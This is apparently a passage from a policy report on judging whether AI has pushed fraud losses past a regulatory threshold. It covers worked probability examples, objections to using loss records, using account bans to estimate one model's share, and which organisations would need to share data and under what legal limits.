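Suppose the regulator requires further safeguards once AI adds more than 10% to the fraud losses that would otherwise have occurred. Suppose also that reported losses rise from $1 billion to $1.26 billion, matching the 26% rise in losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Whether AI has crossed the threshold depends on how much losses would have grown without it.

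| Growth without AI | Losses without AI ($ million) | Added by AI ($ million) | AI's addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1,260 | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | 1,200 | 60 | 5% |
| 14.5% | 1,145 | 115 | 10% |
| 5% | 1,050 | 210 | 20% |

All four rows fit the reported total equally well. A small change in reporting can also determine whether the estimate crosses the threshold. If the share of losses that victims report rose from 50% to 53%, that alone would raise the reported total by 6%, and true losses would have grown by 19%. If other causes produced growth of 14.5%, AI would then have added about 4%, well below the threshold.

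The regulator can still estimate the probability that AI crossed the threshold. Suppose past years suggest that losses would have grown by 10% without AI, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. AI crossed the threshold if growth without it would have been below 14.5%. With no other evidence about AI's effect, the probability of this is about two in three. A good comparison group, such as a similar fraud in which AI helps little, might reduce the standard deviation to 4 points. If the central estimate stayed at 10%, the probability would rise to about 87%.

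Waiting for the better estimate may not be worthwhile. Suppose the safeguards cost $20 million, and would prevent $60 million of fraud if AI had crossed the threshold and none if it hadn't. They are worth their cost on average once the probability that AI has crossed the threshold exceeds one in three, so the regulator should act on the cruder figure. A rule that demands proof of a 10% rise would almost never take effect.

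Lukosiute and colleagues suggest giving this judgement to a standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists. The panel would follow a representative set of crimes, gather signs of AI use in each, and periodically estimate whether AI's cumulative effect had passed a level such as 20%. They propose watching the labour market in fraud as well as test results and recorded incidents. If scam compounds stopped recruiting people to write messages while their revenue held steady, the panel would have good evidence of automation, even though total losses had not changed.

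### Objections to using loss records

Loss records take months or years to fill in, which is too late to help decide whether to release a model. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so only one report in every two to four would have a new yearly fraud total. The records can still improve the forecast for the next model and show whether a model already in use needs tighter controls. A company can add controls to a model that it runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, so decisions about releasing one have to rely mostly on the forecast.

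A second difficulty is that gangs use many models, some of which have no owner who could restrict them. A regulator can reasonably set one threshold for the harm from all models together and require every developer to strengthen its safeguards when the total crosses it. But a gang can keep using an open-weight model it already has, so safeguards on new models may achieve little, and the money may be better spent on banks' defences. Anthropic's policy partly accounts for shared harm. Its board and an independent trust must both approve the risk report if the risk from the whole industry is high and the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on its own marginal risk being small.

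One model's share is harder to isolate, but account bans offer a way to try. The developer, not the gang, chooses the date of a ban, so a tracing company could compare the gang's revenue in the months before and after. If revenue fell by only 2%, the model was adding little beyond what the gang could get elsewhere. But developers may catch gangs when the gangs are unusually active, and revenue would then have fallen even without a ban. Comparing the banned gangs with gangs whose accounts happened to wait longer for review would help correct for this, provided the developer didn't delay any bans for the sake of the study.

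A small measured effect can also mean that safeguards are working. Suppose SaferAI's method, which assumes that criminals get round every safeguard, predicts a 30% rise in fraud, but the records show a 5% rise. The safeguards may have prevented most of the harm, or the prediction may have been too high. The revenue of gangs that run unrestricted models on their own computers could help to show which explanation is right. If it rose by 30%, the prediction was probably sound, and a developer would be making a serious mistake if it removed its safeguards because fraud had barely risen.

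Finally, dollar estimates leave out much of the worst harm from these crimes. GovAI's baseline excludes victims' distress and the suffering of trafficked workers, which may well exceed the costs it counts. UN estimates suggest that gangs in Myanmar and Cambodia may be forcing about 220,000 people to run scams. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that AI could reduce the demand for such workers by replacing them, or increase it by making each one more profitable. Either could happen while fraud revenue stayed the same. It is probably best to report these harms in their own units, with their own thresholds. Anterola and colleagues do this for biological weapons by counting casualties instead of converting deaths into dollars.

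### Who would have to share which data

No single organisation holds enough data to calibrate a forecast.

| Holder | Data needed | Use | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Dated losses and stopped payments, by type of fraud | Baseline and attempts | Customer confidentiality |
| Cryptocurrency exchanges | Payments to known scam addresses, by customers' country | Matching complaints to the blockchain | Privacy laws that differ between countries |
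| Tracing companies | Scam addresses, when they found each one, and payments to AI vendors | Coverage and the multiplier | The lists are what they sell |
| AI developers | Dates of bans for fraud, and payment addresses in those accounts | Which gangs used AI, and when | Users' privacy and wrongful bans |
| Police | Individual complaints and records from seized computers | Checks on all the others | Continuing investigations |

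Developers would also have to let outsiders measure how well their safeguards work. Anterola and colleagues list what an auditor would need, including how often identity checks accept a false customer and how often users get round a model's refusals. Nobody can currently require developers to provide these figures for a threshold shared by all companies. SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, not for exceeding a common limit.

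The law restricts some of this sharing. American banks may not reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report, although this secrecy doesn't cover the underlying transactions. The USA PATRIOT Act lets financial institutions, but not AI developers, exchange information about suspected money laundering. European data protection law requires a specific purpose, allows only the data needed for it, and puts extra limits on information about criminal offences. Researchers can often work within these rules, but a general pool of everyone's fraud data would be hard to justify.

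A scam address in a chat may come from a victim who pasted it in to ask whether the investment was genuine. Developers should therefore search only accounts they have banned for fraud, and allow for some of those bans being mistaken.

Private set intersection is a cryptographic method that lets two organisations find the payment addresses their lists have in common without revealing the rest. It is safer than replacing each address with a scrambled code before sharing it, which gives little protection because anyone can scramble every address on a public blockchain in the same way and look for matches.

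For example, a developer might hold 500 addresses from banned accounts, of which 120 also appear on a tracing company's list. The tracing company could divide the operations behind those 120 into groups of at least 20 and publish only each group's total revenue for the six months before the bans and the six months after. An outside researcher could then estimate how the bans affected revenue without seeing any names, conversations or addresses.
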